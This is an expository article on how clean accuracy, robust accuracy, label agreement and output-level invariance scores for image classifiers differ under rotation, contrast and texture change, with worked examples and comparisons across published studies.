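# Invariance scores for image classifiers under rotation, contrast and texture change

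## What do clean accuracy, robust accuracy and invariance each measure?

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and training adjusts their internal numbers until their answers mostly match the labels on a set of example images. The usual measure of a finished classifier is its accuracy on a held-out test set, which consists of labelled images not used in training. This accuracy does not show how the classifier will respond when the camera is tilted or the light fades. A classifier is invariant to a change in the image if the change does not alter its answer. Researchers score invariance in several ways, and some of the scores also depend on whether the answer is right. Papers do not always distinguish these scores from those that measure invariance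 alone.

The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the predicted label is the class with the highest logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph the logits 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. Softmax then yields probabilities of about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the predicted label is cat. The largest probability, 0.936, is the classifier's confidence. The difference between the two highest logits, here 3, is its margin.

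Three kinds of image change recur in the tests. Rotation turns the picture. A handwritten 7 tilted by 30 degrees is still a 7. A contrast change rescales the pixel values, so a photograph of a dog becomes flatter and dimmer but still shows the same dog. A texture change alters the fine surface pattern but keeps the outlines, as when a cat's individual hairs blur away and its shape remains. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*, built tests from all three. They rotated images clockwise by 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. For contrast, they divided the pixel values by two and by four, and did the same to the photographic negative. For texture, they used a Fourier transform, which separates slow from rapid variation across an image, and removed the most rapid variation at four levels of severity.

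A transformation set is the set of image changes that a test applies, including the identity, which leaves the image unchanged. Every change in the set must preserve the true label. Wang and colleagues list this condition as their first assumption. For digits, rotations of up to 60 degrees meet it, but a rotation of 180 degrees does not, because it turns a 6 into a 9.

### Three shares of one test set

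The test set has N images. Image xᵢ has the true label yᵢ, and ŷ(a(xᵢ)) is the label the classifier gives it after transformation a from the set A.

Clean accuracy, C, is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier labels correctly:

C = (1/N) × number of images with ŷ(xᵢ) = yᵢ

Robust accuracy, R, is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every member of the transformation set:

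R = (1/N) × number of images with ŷ(a(xᵢ)) = yᵢ for every a in A

R is also called worst-case accuracy, because an image counts only if the classifier gets it right under whichever change does the most harm.

Label agreement, G, is the share of test images that receive one and the same label, right or wrong, under every member:

G = (1/N) × number of images with ŷ(a(xᵢ)) = ŷ(xᵢ) for every a in A

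Clean accuracy and robust accuracy require true labels, but invariance requires only the classifier's predictions, so a tester can compute it on unlabelled photographs.

R and G are stricter than they may look because they require success on every transformation in the set. If a classifier fails on one tenth of the images at 30 degrees and on a different tenth at 60 degrees, its accuracy at each angle is 90 per cent, but its robust accuracy is at most 80 per cent. Adding transformations to a set can lower R and G but never raise them, so scores from different sets are not comparable.

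Several published scores resemble G but average over the changes. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Can we have it all?*, define a "rate of invariance" as the probability that the predicted label stays the same under a rotation drawn at random from a range. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, apply six mild changes to each image, including rotation and contrast, and record the fraction of changes that leave the original label in place. An image that keeps its label under five of the six changes scores five sixths on their measure but counts as zero in G.

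The average and the strict count can differ widely. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports both for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. For one small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, rotation changed the answer on 12.2 per cent of the altered copies, and 16.6 per cent of the images had at least one copy with a changed answer. Across all the changes tested, which also included shifts, crops, rescaling and overlaid text, the figures were 7.9 and 37.6 per cent. The same answers are therefore 92 per cent stable by the average and 62 per cent by the strict count, G.

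### How the three numbers constrain each other

If the transformation set includes the identity, an image counts towards R exactly when it counts towards both C and G. An image that counts towards R is labelled correctly under every transformation in the set. This includes the identity, so the unmodified image is labelled correctly, and the label never changes because it is always the true one. Conversely, if the classifier labels the unmodified image correctly and the label never changes, the label is correct under every transformation. Without the identity in the set, a classifier could be wrong on the upright image and right on every rotated copy, so the image would count towards R but not C.

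An overlap cannot be larger than either of the groups that overlap, so R is at most the smaller of C and G. For the lower limit, consider the images that do not count towards R. Each of them is wrong when unmodified, or unstable, or both. The share 1 − R is therefore at most (1 − C) + (1 − G), and rearranging gives R ≥ C + G − 1. Put together:

C + G − 1 ≤ R ≤ min(C, G)

*Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry* (Jawandhia, Sinha et al., 2026) gives the same algebra for language models that solve one geometry problem in three equivalent forms.

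Suppose we test three classifiers on 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes. The third ignores the image and always gives the same answer.

| | Correct unmodified (C) | Label never changes (G) | Both (R) | Right but fragile (C − R) | Stable but wrong (G − R) | Wrong and unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 950 | 940 | 910 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Model 2 | 950 | 400 | 380 | 570 | 20 | 30 |
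| Always the same answer | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

Models 1 and 2 have the same clean accuracy, with 950 correct answers each, but they differ in how many of those answers are stable. Model 1 has 910 stable correct answers and 40 fragile ones, meaning that at least one transformation in the set makes the model's answer wrong. Most of Model 2's correct answers are fragile. By the inequality, robust accuracy is between 890 and 940 images for Model 1 and between 350 and 400 for Model 2. For the classifier that always gives the same answer, both limits are 100.

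That last classifier is the reason for not reporting G alone, since it has perfect label agreement but is useless. Its C and R are also equal, so a tester who treats "no accuracy lost under rotation" as a sign of quality would rank it above Model 1. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives a parallel case for small pixel changes. It splits the robust error, which corresponds to 1 − R, into the ordinary error on unmodified inputs and a "boundary error", the share of correct answers that a small change could overturn. The boundary error matches the fragile correct answers in the table.

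Zhang and colleagues then construct a two-class problem in which the correct class alternates over very short intervals of the input. The best possible classifier makes no ordinary errors there, but a small change to the input can flip any of its answers, so its robust error is 100 per cent. A classifier that always says "positive" is wrong half the time and has no boundary error, so its robust error is 50 per cent. Judged by robust error alone, the classifier that ignores its input is better. The construction is artificial, but it shows that R, too, should be reported with C.

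Label agreement, like clean accuracy, can be split in two. It includes both stable right answers and stable wrong ones. Kalita and Singh found stable wrong answers in models for OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans, where the average consistency of the predictions was well above their accuracy. This was partly because the classes occur in different proportions in the training and test data, and correcting for this closed about 40 per cent of the gap. Their consistency score combines label stability with changes in confidence, so it is not G, but the errors are of the kind that belong in the third row of the table. Checking a prediction against altered copies of its image cannot expose such an error, because the predicted label is the same for every copy.

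G is at least R and at most R + (1 − C), because the gap G − R consists of stable wrong answers, which cannot outnumber the wrong answers on unmodified images. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) tested classifiers on a grid of rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about a tenth of the image. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, clean accuracy was 99 per cent and worst-case accuracy was 26 per cent. Label agreement must then have been between 26 and about 27 per cent, so measuring it would have added almost nothing. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, the two accuracies were 76 and 31 per cent, so label agreement could have been anywhere from 31 to 55 per cent. Measuring G is therefore most useful when accuracy is moderate, or when there are no true labels from which to compute R.

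A common shortcut skips both R and G and compares accuracy before and after a single change. This gives only a net figure. As *TIVS* (2026), a paper on models that process images together with text, explains, the change in the number of correct answers equals the number of wrong answers that became right minus the number of right answers that became wrong. If the two are equal, accuracy stays the same even though individual answers change. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), which tests models that locate items on a computer screen, comes close to this. A change of visual style flipped 698 of 4,680 predictions, or 14.9 per cent. Of these, 378 got worse and 320 got better, and the net change in accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rotations of Wani and colleagues turned 390 right answers wrong and 262 wrong answers right, so the drop in accuracy reflects a net loss of 128 correct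 answers, although 652 answers changed between right and wrong. With more than two possible answers, the net figure also misses changes from one wrong label to another.

*Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) calls all scores of this type indirect, because they use changes in accuracy to estimate invariance. Worst-case accuracy is indirect in the same sense, but some researchers use it to measure invariance. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, define a function as invariant if its output is the same for all transformed versions of an image. They then assess this "transformation set invariance" by worst-case accuracy, which is R. A classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly invariant by their definition but scores 10 per cent on their test. This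 mismatch does little harm for their purpose, because they wanted classifiers that are accurate as well as stable.

### When the label stays and the output moves

Label agreement depends only on which class comes first. Output invariance measures how little the classifier's numerical outputs or internal features change under a transformation, whatever label results. Suppose rotating the cat photograph changes its logits from 4, 1 and 0 to 2, 1.5 and 0. The probabilities become about 0.574, 0.348 and 0.078. The label is still cat, so the image counts in full towards G, but the probability of dog has risen more than sevenfold and the logit margin has shrunk from 3 to 0.5.

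*Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (2018) measures invariance at this level, as the difference between the softmax outputs for an image and for its transformed copy. The nearest-neighbour invariance score of Wang and colleagues also uses outputs. It measures how often an image's closest neighbours in output space are its own transformed copies.

A small change in a classifier's probabilities can change its label. If the probabilities for three classes move from 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 to 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33, the label switches from the first class to the second. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022) use a case like this in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* to argue against scores that compare only the overall shape of two softmax outputs. They also object to comparing labels alone, because this treats a classifier that keeps its label with high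 confidence and one that barely keeps it as equally invariant. The second objection matters for a program that passes doubtful images to a person, but not for one that acts on the label alone, since it behaves the same in both cases.

Kalita and Singh prove how the two levels connect. For a label to flip, some rival logit must catch up with the leading one, so the fall of the leader and the rise of the rival must together make up the margin. It follows that a flip is possible only if

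margin ≤ √2 × length of the logit displacement

where the displacement is the list of changes in the logits, and its length is the square root of the sum of their squares. For the cat the changes are −2, +0.5 and 0. The length is about 2.06, and multiplying by √2 gives 2.92. The original margin was 3, so no displacement of that length could have altered the label. Had the dog's logit started at 3 instead of 1, the same changes would have put dog ahead by 3.5 to 2. Label agreement thus depends on two quantities at once, how far the logits move and how wide the margin was to begin with. Two classifiers whose logits move equally far can differ in G because one of them starts with wider margins.

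"Output" can mean several things, including logits and softmax probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a score computed on logits can show a change when one computed on probabilities shows none. The network's internal features can also shift. Wani and colleagues compared their vision-language model's internal state before and after each image change using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was around 0.99 for shifted and cropped images under one style of prompt, and fell to 0.866 for images with overlaid text. They found that models often keep the same answer despite substantial internal drift, and they interpret this drift as a hidden weakness that a further disturbance might expose.

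That reading is plausible, but the drift alone doesn't establish it. Kalita and Singh looked for a related signal in image classifiers by checking whether, among predictions with similar margins, those whose logits moved more were wrong more often. On unmodified test data, they hardly were. Displacement reached 0.515 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of right predictions from wrong ones. Internal features may behave differently from logits, and the two studies used different kinds of model. Still, movement in features or logits while the label stays the same is not by itself evidence that the label is wrong.

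### Two meanings of adversarial training

Attempts to raise these scores mostly change the training data. Augmentation means training on transformed copies of the images alongside the originals, and is called vanilla augmentation when it has no further constraint. A more demanding form finds, for each image, the transformation in the allowed set that currently gives the highest loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) and trains on the resulting image. Wang and colleagues (2020) describe this method under the heading "Worst-case Augmentation (Adversarial Training)". Yang and colleagues also call it adversarial training, for rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels, and acknowledge that they borrow another field's vocabulary for these spatial changes.

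In that other field, and in most of the literature, adversarial training means training on images with small changes to individual pixels, each within a fixed bound and chosen by an algorithm to cause errors. Kamath and colleagues use the term this way and contrast it with augmentation with random rotations. Engstrom and colleagues tried both a pixel version and a spatial version of adversarial training and listed them separately. For the pixel version, they generated bounded changes by following the gradient of the loss. For the spatial version, they drew ten random combinations of rotation and shift for each image and trained on the one with the highest loss.

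The two practices share a name but change images differently. A slight rotation moves every edge across the pixel grid, so the summed pixel differences can be very large even though a person hardly notices the rotation. A bounded pixel change can look like faint noise and leaves every edge where it was. To distinguish them, we can call the spatial practice "worst-case augmentation" and the other "pixel adversarial training".

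"Robust accuracy" is used in the same two ways, and testers can measure one more accurately than the other. With five rotation angles, a tester can run the classifier on all five and compute R exactly for that set. There are far too many possible pixel changes within a bound to try them all, so testers use an attack algorithm to search for harmful ones. If the attack misses some, the classifier looks more robust than it is.

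Either kind of training can include a consistency penalty, an extra term in the loss that grows with the difference between the outputs for an image and for its transformed copy. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) call this alignment regularization in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*. In the simplest version, the term is the squared distance between the two sets of logits, multiplied by a weight that the experimenter chooses. The penalty doesn't use the true labels, so on its own it rewards output invariance whether the answers are right or wrong. With a small weight, it has no effect. Wang and colleagues point out that with a very large weight, training drifts towards a trivial solution that maps every image to the same output, as the third classifier in the table does.

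## Why does clean accuracy miss differences in invariance?

Models 1 and 2 in the table of three classifiers had the same clean accuracy but very different label agreement. This can also happen with real classifiers, because a test set usually comes from the same collection as the training images and reflects the same habits of photography. People hold the camera level, put the subject in the middle and wait for decent light. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) call this "photographer's bias" in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, and blame it for part of the trouble that large pretrained models have with unusual views.

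Suppose one test photograph in a hundred shows its subject tilted by 30 degrees or more. Two classifiers both label 95 per cent of the other photographs correctly, but one is right on 90 per cent of the tilted ones and the other on only 20 per cent. Their clean accuracies are 94.95 and 94.25 per cent. The 70-point difference on tilted photographs becomes a difference of only 0.7 points in clean accuracy. That is about one standard error for an accuracy near 95 per cent on 1,000 images, so a tester using that many images could not reliably tell the two classifiers apart.

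Training does little to prevent differences in invariance. It lowers the average loss over the training images, so errors on a kind of image that is missing from them don't affect the loss. Developers routinely add transformed copies, but they usually use only a few kinds of transformation. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) reports that the training recipe for Google's ViT, a vision transformer, uses random crops and horizontal flips. These vary the subject's position and size and mirror it, but they never tilt or dim it. The classifier's behaviour on tilted images then depends on its architecture and on the few tilted examples in the data.

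### One-pixel shifts

Shifts are a revealing case because ordinary training includes them. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested six pretrained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. They showed each network pairs of images made from 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a one-pixel shift between the two images in each pair. In one protocol, the pair was two crops of the same photograph, taken one pixel apart. In another, they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel.

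The three networks from the PyTorch library changed their predicted label in 6 to 7 per cent of the cropped pairs and 18 to 20 per cent of the pairs on black. A ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, changed its label in 6 per cent of the cropped pairs and 20 per cent of the pairs on black. Another trained ResNet-50, from the Keras library, changed its label in 14 and 29 per cent respectively. The architecture alone therefore does not determine how stable a network will be.

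Azulay and Weiss distinguish full invariance, which holds for any image, from partial invariance, which holds only for images similar to those in the training set. This distinction answers a possible objection that the test is unfair because small pictures on black backgrounds are unlike anything in the training data. In ImageNet, almost every Tibetan terrier appears as a centred close-up of the face. A network can reach zero training error by being invariant to shifts of such close-ups, and nothing in training rewards invariance to shifts of a distant terrier in a field.

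They tested this on ordinary cropped photographs. To measure how typical each photograph was, they compared the networks' internal features for it with those for its ten nearest training images. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the predicted label of the most typical photographs, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30 per cent of the time, even though the crops were made the same way as the training images. Clean accuracy depends mostly on the typical images, where the learned invariance holds.

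The architecture also affects invariance. Suppose a filter responds only when an eye is exactly at its centre. If the image shifts, the response shifts with it, and the sum of the responses over all positions stays the same. But most networks save computation by keeping only every second position at several stages, so the response may fall on a position that the network discards. In one of the networks tested, these stages together reduce the resolution by a factor of 60 in each direction, so exact invariance is guaranteed for only one shift in 3,600.

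Azulay and Weiss also trained two small networks, one with this subsampling and one without, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Both reached about 80 per cent accuracy, but only the network without subsampling was exactly invariant to shifts, even for images of a size it had not been trained on.

More invariance is not always better. Azulay and Weiss warn that guaranteeing invariance for every possible input may lower accuracy on data with a strong photographer's bias, where an object's position and orientation help identify it. Clean accuracy is a fair guide to the performance of a classifier that will only receive such photographs.

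### Falling contrast

Contrast shows the same divergence, with people as a reference point. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, reduced contrast by pulling every pixel towards mid-grey. At a contrast level c between 0 and 1, a pixel value v, also between 0 and 1, becomes

cv + (1 − c)/2

At 10 per cent contrast, all pixel values lie between 0.45 and 0.55. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. The networks chose from the same 16.

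*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) reports an earlier version of the experiment. At full contrast, the human average and two networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, all had accuracies of about 91 to 94 per cent. As contrast fell, GoogLeNet lost accuracy faster than either VGG-16 or the people. At 1 per cent contrast, GoogLeNet and the people were guessing, which gives 6.25 per cent accuracy with 16 categories, while VGG-16 still reached 17.5 per cent. Adding moderate noise reversed the ranking of VGG-16 and the people. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 89.9 to 44.0 per cent, while the people's fell only from 80.5 to 75.1 per cent.

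The 2018 study used twelve kinds of distortion and a newer set of networks. People outperformed the networks slightly at low contrast and by more under rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees. JPEG compression caused some of the loss at low contrast, since networks and people both did better when the images were saved without it.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained ResNet-50-type networks on distorted images. Each network beat the human observers on the distortion it had trained on, so the architecture could handle those distortions. But the skill did not transfer to other distortions. Networks trained on every distortion except one type of noise scored only 11 to 14 per cent on the omitted type, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70 per cent. Good performance on the training conditions, even a varied set of them, gave almost no indication of performance on the omitted one.

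### Accuracy and invariance side by side in 2026

Rahman, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees*, report four measures for three widely used pretrained models. Two of the models are a ResNet-50 and a ViT. The third is DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained without labels on 142 million images. The measures are:

- **Accuracy (Acc)**, which is clean accuracy, C.
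- **Augmented accuracy (aAcc)**, the accuracy on randomly rotated test images, here within 30 degrees either way.
- **Combined accuracy (cAcc)**, the geometric mean √(Acc × aAcc).
- **Invariance error (iErr)**, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the softmax probabilities for an image and for its rotated copy.

If the classifier gives class k the probability pₖ on the original image and qₖ on the rotated one, the divergence is

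Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it does not use the true label. For the cat photograph whose top probability fell from 0.936 to 0.574 under rotation, it is about 0.34.

The table gives the values for the unmodified models. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. The first three measures are percentages, and the invariance error is multiplied by 100.

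| Test set | Model | Acc | aAcc | cAcc | iErr × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.79 | 96.62 | 97.20 | 7.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | DINOv2 | 98.81 | 97.27 | 98.04 | 8.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 96.32 | 91.15 | 93.70 | 27.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT | 86.36 | 84.09 | 85.22 | 23.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | DINOv2 | 91.01 | 85.52 | 88.22 | 43.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 83.10 | 73.73 | 78.28 | 59.36 |
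| ImageNet | ViT | 81.67 | 77.29 | 79.40 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet | DINOv2 | 84.27 | 82.82 | 83.52 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 77.91 | 75.12 | 76.48 | 0.24 |

All three accuracy measures rank the models in the same order on every test set, with DINOv2 first, ViT second and ResNet-50 last. The invariance error gives a different order each time. On CIFAR-100, DINOv2's invariance error is 1.8 times that of ViT, and rotation lowers its accuracy by 5.5 points, compared with 2.3 for ViT. On ImageNet, DINOv2 is the most invariant of the three and ViT the least. ViT is 3.8 points more accurate than ResNet-50 there, but its invariance error is 1.5 times as large. Combined accuracy doesn't show these differences because high clean accuracy can offset a large loss under rotation.

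The invariance errors can be compared only within the same test set. Rotation reduces ViT's accuracy more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, but ViT's invariance error is more than sixty times smaller on ImageNet.

Rahman and colleagues also modified the models to make their layers more equivariant to rotation. A layer is equivariant if rotating its input changes its output in a predictable way. Their method removes the parts of the weights that rotation affects most, with an adjustable cut-off. On ImageNet, it barely changed ResNet-50's clean accuracy, from 77.91 to 77.96 per cent, but cut its invariance error from 0.24 to 0.11. Accuracy on rotated images rose by only 0.4 points. Clean accuracy therefore did not reflect a large change in the outputs, although that change corrected few labels.

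Another method in the same comparison, a canonicalizer, predicts how an image is rotated and turns it to a standard orientation before classifying it. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, it made the outputs steadier, cutting the invariance error from 59.36 to 19.07, but clean accuracy fell by 10.2 points and accuracy on rotated images fell by 1.6 points.

### Have scale and varied data closed the gap?

The problem has shrunk to some extent with scale, as one might expect, since a training set of hundreds of millions of varied images presumably includes many tilted and dim ones. On ImageNet, DINOv2 loses 1.5 points of accuracy when rotations stay within 30 degrees and 3.9 points when they range up to 60, while ResNet-50 loses 2.8 and 7.2.

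In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested the idea with small shifts like those from turning a camera slightly, where a little of the scene leaves the picture at one edge and a little more enters at the other. They checked whether any allowed shift changes the predicted label. They call the result adversarial robustness, but it is label agreement, G, because it does not depend on the true label. The table gives their percentages for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt-L is a large modern convolutional network, and AFC is a convolutional network redesigned to avoid the subsampling problem.

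| Model | Accuracy | G, one-pixel shifts | G, nine-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFC | 74.91 | 97.28 | 87.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.74 | 86.45 | 69.78 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.47 | 94.35 | 85.65 |
| DINOv2 | 84.11 | 93.45 | 84.16 |

The larger models are more stable than ResNet-50, but AFC is more stable still, even though its accuracy is about nine points below DINOv2's. AFC and ResNet-50 are within two points of each other in accuracy but almost 11 points apart in label agreement under one-pixel shifts. OpenCLIP learned to match images with captions from about two billion pairs, but that much data did not by itself make it stable under these shifts. Its label agreement was 85.4 per cent, slightly below ResNet-50's.

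*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested models of the CLIP type, which label an image by comparing it with written class names. On rotated images, a large model had an accuracy of 57.4 per cent and a small one 30.1 per cent. Because these are accuracies, not invariance scores, the difference also includes the large model's greater general ability. The large model averaged 56.8 per cent on the benchmark, which suggests that the images were hard for reasons other than rotation. Larger models did better throughout, but size alone did not guarantee robustness. Some of the largest still made many errors driven by the background when the scale changed.

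Singhal and colleagues test the photographer's bias explanation more directly. Their method generates several versions of an input image, uses two pretrained models to select the one that looks most like an ordinary photograph, and passes it to the classifier. On computer renderings of objects seen from difficult angles, they report 50 per cent higher accuracy than a fine-tuned CLIP model achieved without this step. The gain came from changing the view, with no further training. The classifier could recognise many of these objects, but not from the original angle, as one would expect if its training images had mostly shown them from typical angles.

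### Recognising a rotation is a different task

Vision-language models often do badly on rotation tests, but these tests do not always measure invariance. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed six such models pairs of images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. On photographs turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, GPT-5.2 recognised 99.0 per cent of the true rotations and Gemini-2.5-Pro 85.3 per cent. On handwritten characters from 50 scripts, turned by 10 to 90 degrees, they recognised 70.2 and 55.1 per cent. A smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered "no" almost every time and recognised 0.5 per cent of the rotated photographs.

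Gemini-2.5-Pro was more accurate on the scaling task than on the rotation task, scoring 99.8 per cent versus 92.7 per cent for photographs and 82.6 per cent versus 76.5 per cent for symbolic sketches.

A classifier assigns a class to one image, whereas this task requires judging how two images are related. A perfectly invariant classifier would label a dog and its rotated copy "dog", but it would give a different dog the same label, so its labels could not show whether one image is a rotated copy of the other. A model can also name the object correctly in both images without recognising the rotation. The models did better when Qiu and colleagues asked whether two images contained the same object.

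*RotBench* (2025) asks models to name the angle of rotation rather than classify the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 99 per cent of upright images, 51 per cent of those turned by 90 degrees and 5 per cent of those turned upside down. A model that discarded all information about orientation would have to guess, so a low score is not evidence that a model lacks invariance.

Qiu and colleagues measured invariance more directly, by comparing a model's internal features for an upright image and its rotated copy. On images of characters, the similarity between these features fell as the angle grew, and it fell most for DINOv2. Rahman and colleagues found that DINOv2 was the most stable of their three models on ImageNet photographs. The two studies measured different things, but a model that is stable on photographs cannot be assumed to be stable on drawings or letters.

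### Large rotations, contrast and texture in current models

The rotation results for ImageNet and CIFAR stop at 60 degrees or less and average over angles, so they do not give worst-case accuracy or label agreement. Results from another task suggest that larger turns do more harm. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested DINOv2 on segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. The score for overlap between predicted and true regions was 0.762 on unmodified images and 0.456 after a quarter turn, even though the researchers turned the features back before scoring. Shifting the image with wraparound at the edges left the score at 0.760.

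Recent evidence on contrast is mostly about internal features. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six CLIP and DINOv2 models under nine kinds of change, including contrast and brightness but not rotation. They compared the embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to summarise each image, and judged the models "generally non-robust". Vision transformers were more stable than ResNets of similar size and training under every change. Changes in internal features like these do not show how many labels changed.

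Texture is the least covered of the three changes. The closest tests use blur, which removes fine texture but also softens outlines, so they can't separate the effect of losing texture from that of losing shape. In the 2018 comparison, people outperformed the networks by a larger margin under blur than at low contrast. Liu and colleagues found that blur imitating a view through frosted glass reduced the accuracy of a CLIP-type ImageNet classifier by 9.4 per cent.

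## How is the nearest-neighbour invariance score computed?

The nearest-neighbour invariance score measures whether a classifier's outputs for transformed copies of an image are closer to its output for the original than its outputs for other images are. This comparison is useful because it is hard to judge how much an output has moved under rotation without knowing how far apart the outputs for different images are. Wang and colleagues introduced the score as a practical substitute for a more conventional definition, but the two can disagree completely.

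### The formal definition

Suppose we apply one transformation, a₁, to every test image and record the classifier's outputs. The result is a cloud of points, one per image. A second transformation, a₂, gives a second cloud. Wang and colleagues define their invariance measure as the largest distance between two such clouds, over all pairs of transformations in the set A:

I = max D(Q₁, Q₂) over all a₁, a₂ in A

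Here Q₁ and Q₂ are the distributions of outputs under a₁ and a₂, and D is a distance between distributions. Lower values mean more invariance, and zero means no transformation in the set changes the distribution of outputs.

For D they suggest the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one cloud into the other. When both clouds have the same number of points, this means pairing each point in the first with a point in the second so that the distances add up to as little as possible. Wang and colleagues use the L1 distance between points, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all classes. For the cat photograph whose probabilities moved from 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 to 0.574, 0.348 and 0.078, the L1 distance is 0.362 + 0.301 + 0.061 = 0.724.

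The pairing with the smallest total distance may not match each image with its own copy. Suppose rotation moves one image's probability for the correct class from 0.9 to 0.6 and another's from 0.6 to 0.9. The set of outputs is the same before and after rotation, so the Wasserstein distance is zero, although both probabilities changed by 0.3. Wang and colleagues prove that the smallest-distance pairing matches every image with its own copy if each copy's output is closer to its original's output than to any other image's. The Wasserstein distance is then the sum of the distances between the images' outputs and their copies' outputs.

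That condition often fails. Wang and colleagues (2020) checked it on 1,000 MNIST training images rotated by 60 degrees. It held for 0.5 per cent of the images in a network trained without augmentation, 15.2 per cent with augmentation, and 99.9 per cent with both augmentation and a consistency penalty.

They did not use the Wasserstein distance as the reported score for two reasons. Calculating it exactly requires a search over pairings, which they call "forbiddingly hard", so in the MNIST check they repeatedly took the nearest remaining neighbour instead. This can overestimate the distance but never underestimate it. The distance also has no upper limit, and they wanted a number between 0 and 1 that could be reported alongside clean and robust accuracy.

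The second reason applies to logits but not to softmax probabilities, because the L1 distance between two sets of probabilities is never more than 2. Wang and colleagues describe the output as softmax probabilities in their notation. But in the MNIST check, the distances for the network without augmentation added up to about 218,000, or 218 per image, so they must have used logits or some earlier layer, at least for that check.

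### The algorithm

The bounded score works on one class at a time:

1. Take the n test images of one class, for example all the 7s.
2. Apply each of the t transformations to each image. This gives a pool of n × t copies, including the unmodified images.
3. Choose a query image and compute the L1 distance between its output and the output for every copy in the pool.
4. Select the t copies with the smallest distances.
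5. Count how many of them are copies of the query image, and divide by t.
6. Average over the queries in the class, and then over the classes.

If T is the set of the query's own copies and K the set of its t nearest neighbours, the score for one query is

s = |T ∩ K| / t

The query is at distance zero from itself, so it normally fills one of the t places. The score therefore usually lies between 1/t and 1. The lower bound is 0.2 for the five rotations from 0 to 60 degrees and about 0.167 for the six contrast changes. True labels are used only to sort the images into classes, and the score does not depend on whether the classifier predicts them correctly.

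Wang and colleagues' score has the same form as R-precision, an image retrieval measure described in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020). R-precision is the share of a query's R nearest items that belong to the query's class, where R is the number of stored items of that class (not robust accuracy). Wang and colleagues' score uses copies of the same image in place of members of the same class.

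### A worked example

This example uses a classifier with two classes, three images of the same class, and a transformation set containing the identity and one rotation. The table gives the probability of the correct class. With two classes, the L1 distance is twice the difference between these probabilities, so we can find the nearest neighbours from the differences alone.

| Image | Upright | Rotated | Change | Nearest copy to the upright image, apart from itself | Score |
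|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 | A rotated, at 0.88 | 1 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | A rotated, at 0.88 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 | C rotated, at 0.62 | 1 |

Since t is 2, the score uses each image's two nearest neighbours, the first of which is the image itself. For A and C, the second is their own rotated copy, so each scores 1. For B, the second is the rotated copy of A, which is 0.08 away, while B's own rotated copy is 0.20 away, so B scores 0.5. The final score is the mean, (1 + 0.5 + 1)/3, or 0.83. Every probability in the table is above 0.5, so the classifier labels all six copies correctly, and clean accuracy, robust accuracy and label agreement are all 100 per cent.

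This calculation follows the formal algorithm listing in the 2022 paper, where only the unmodified images are queries and each can be its own neighbour. In the paper's prose description, however, every copy in the pool is a query, and the neighbours come from the "other samples".

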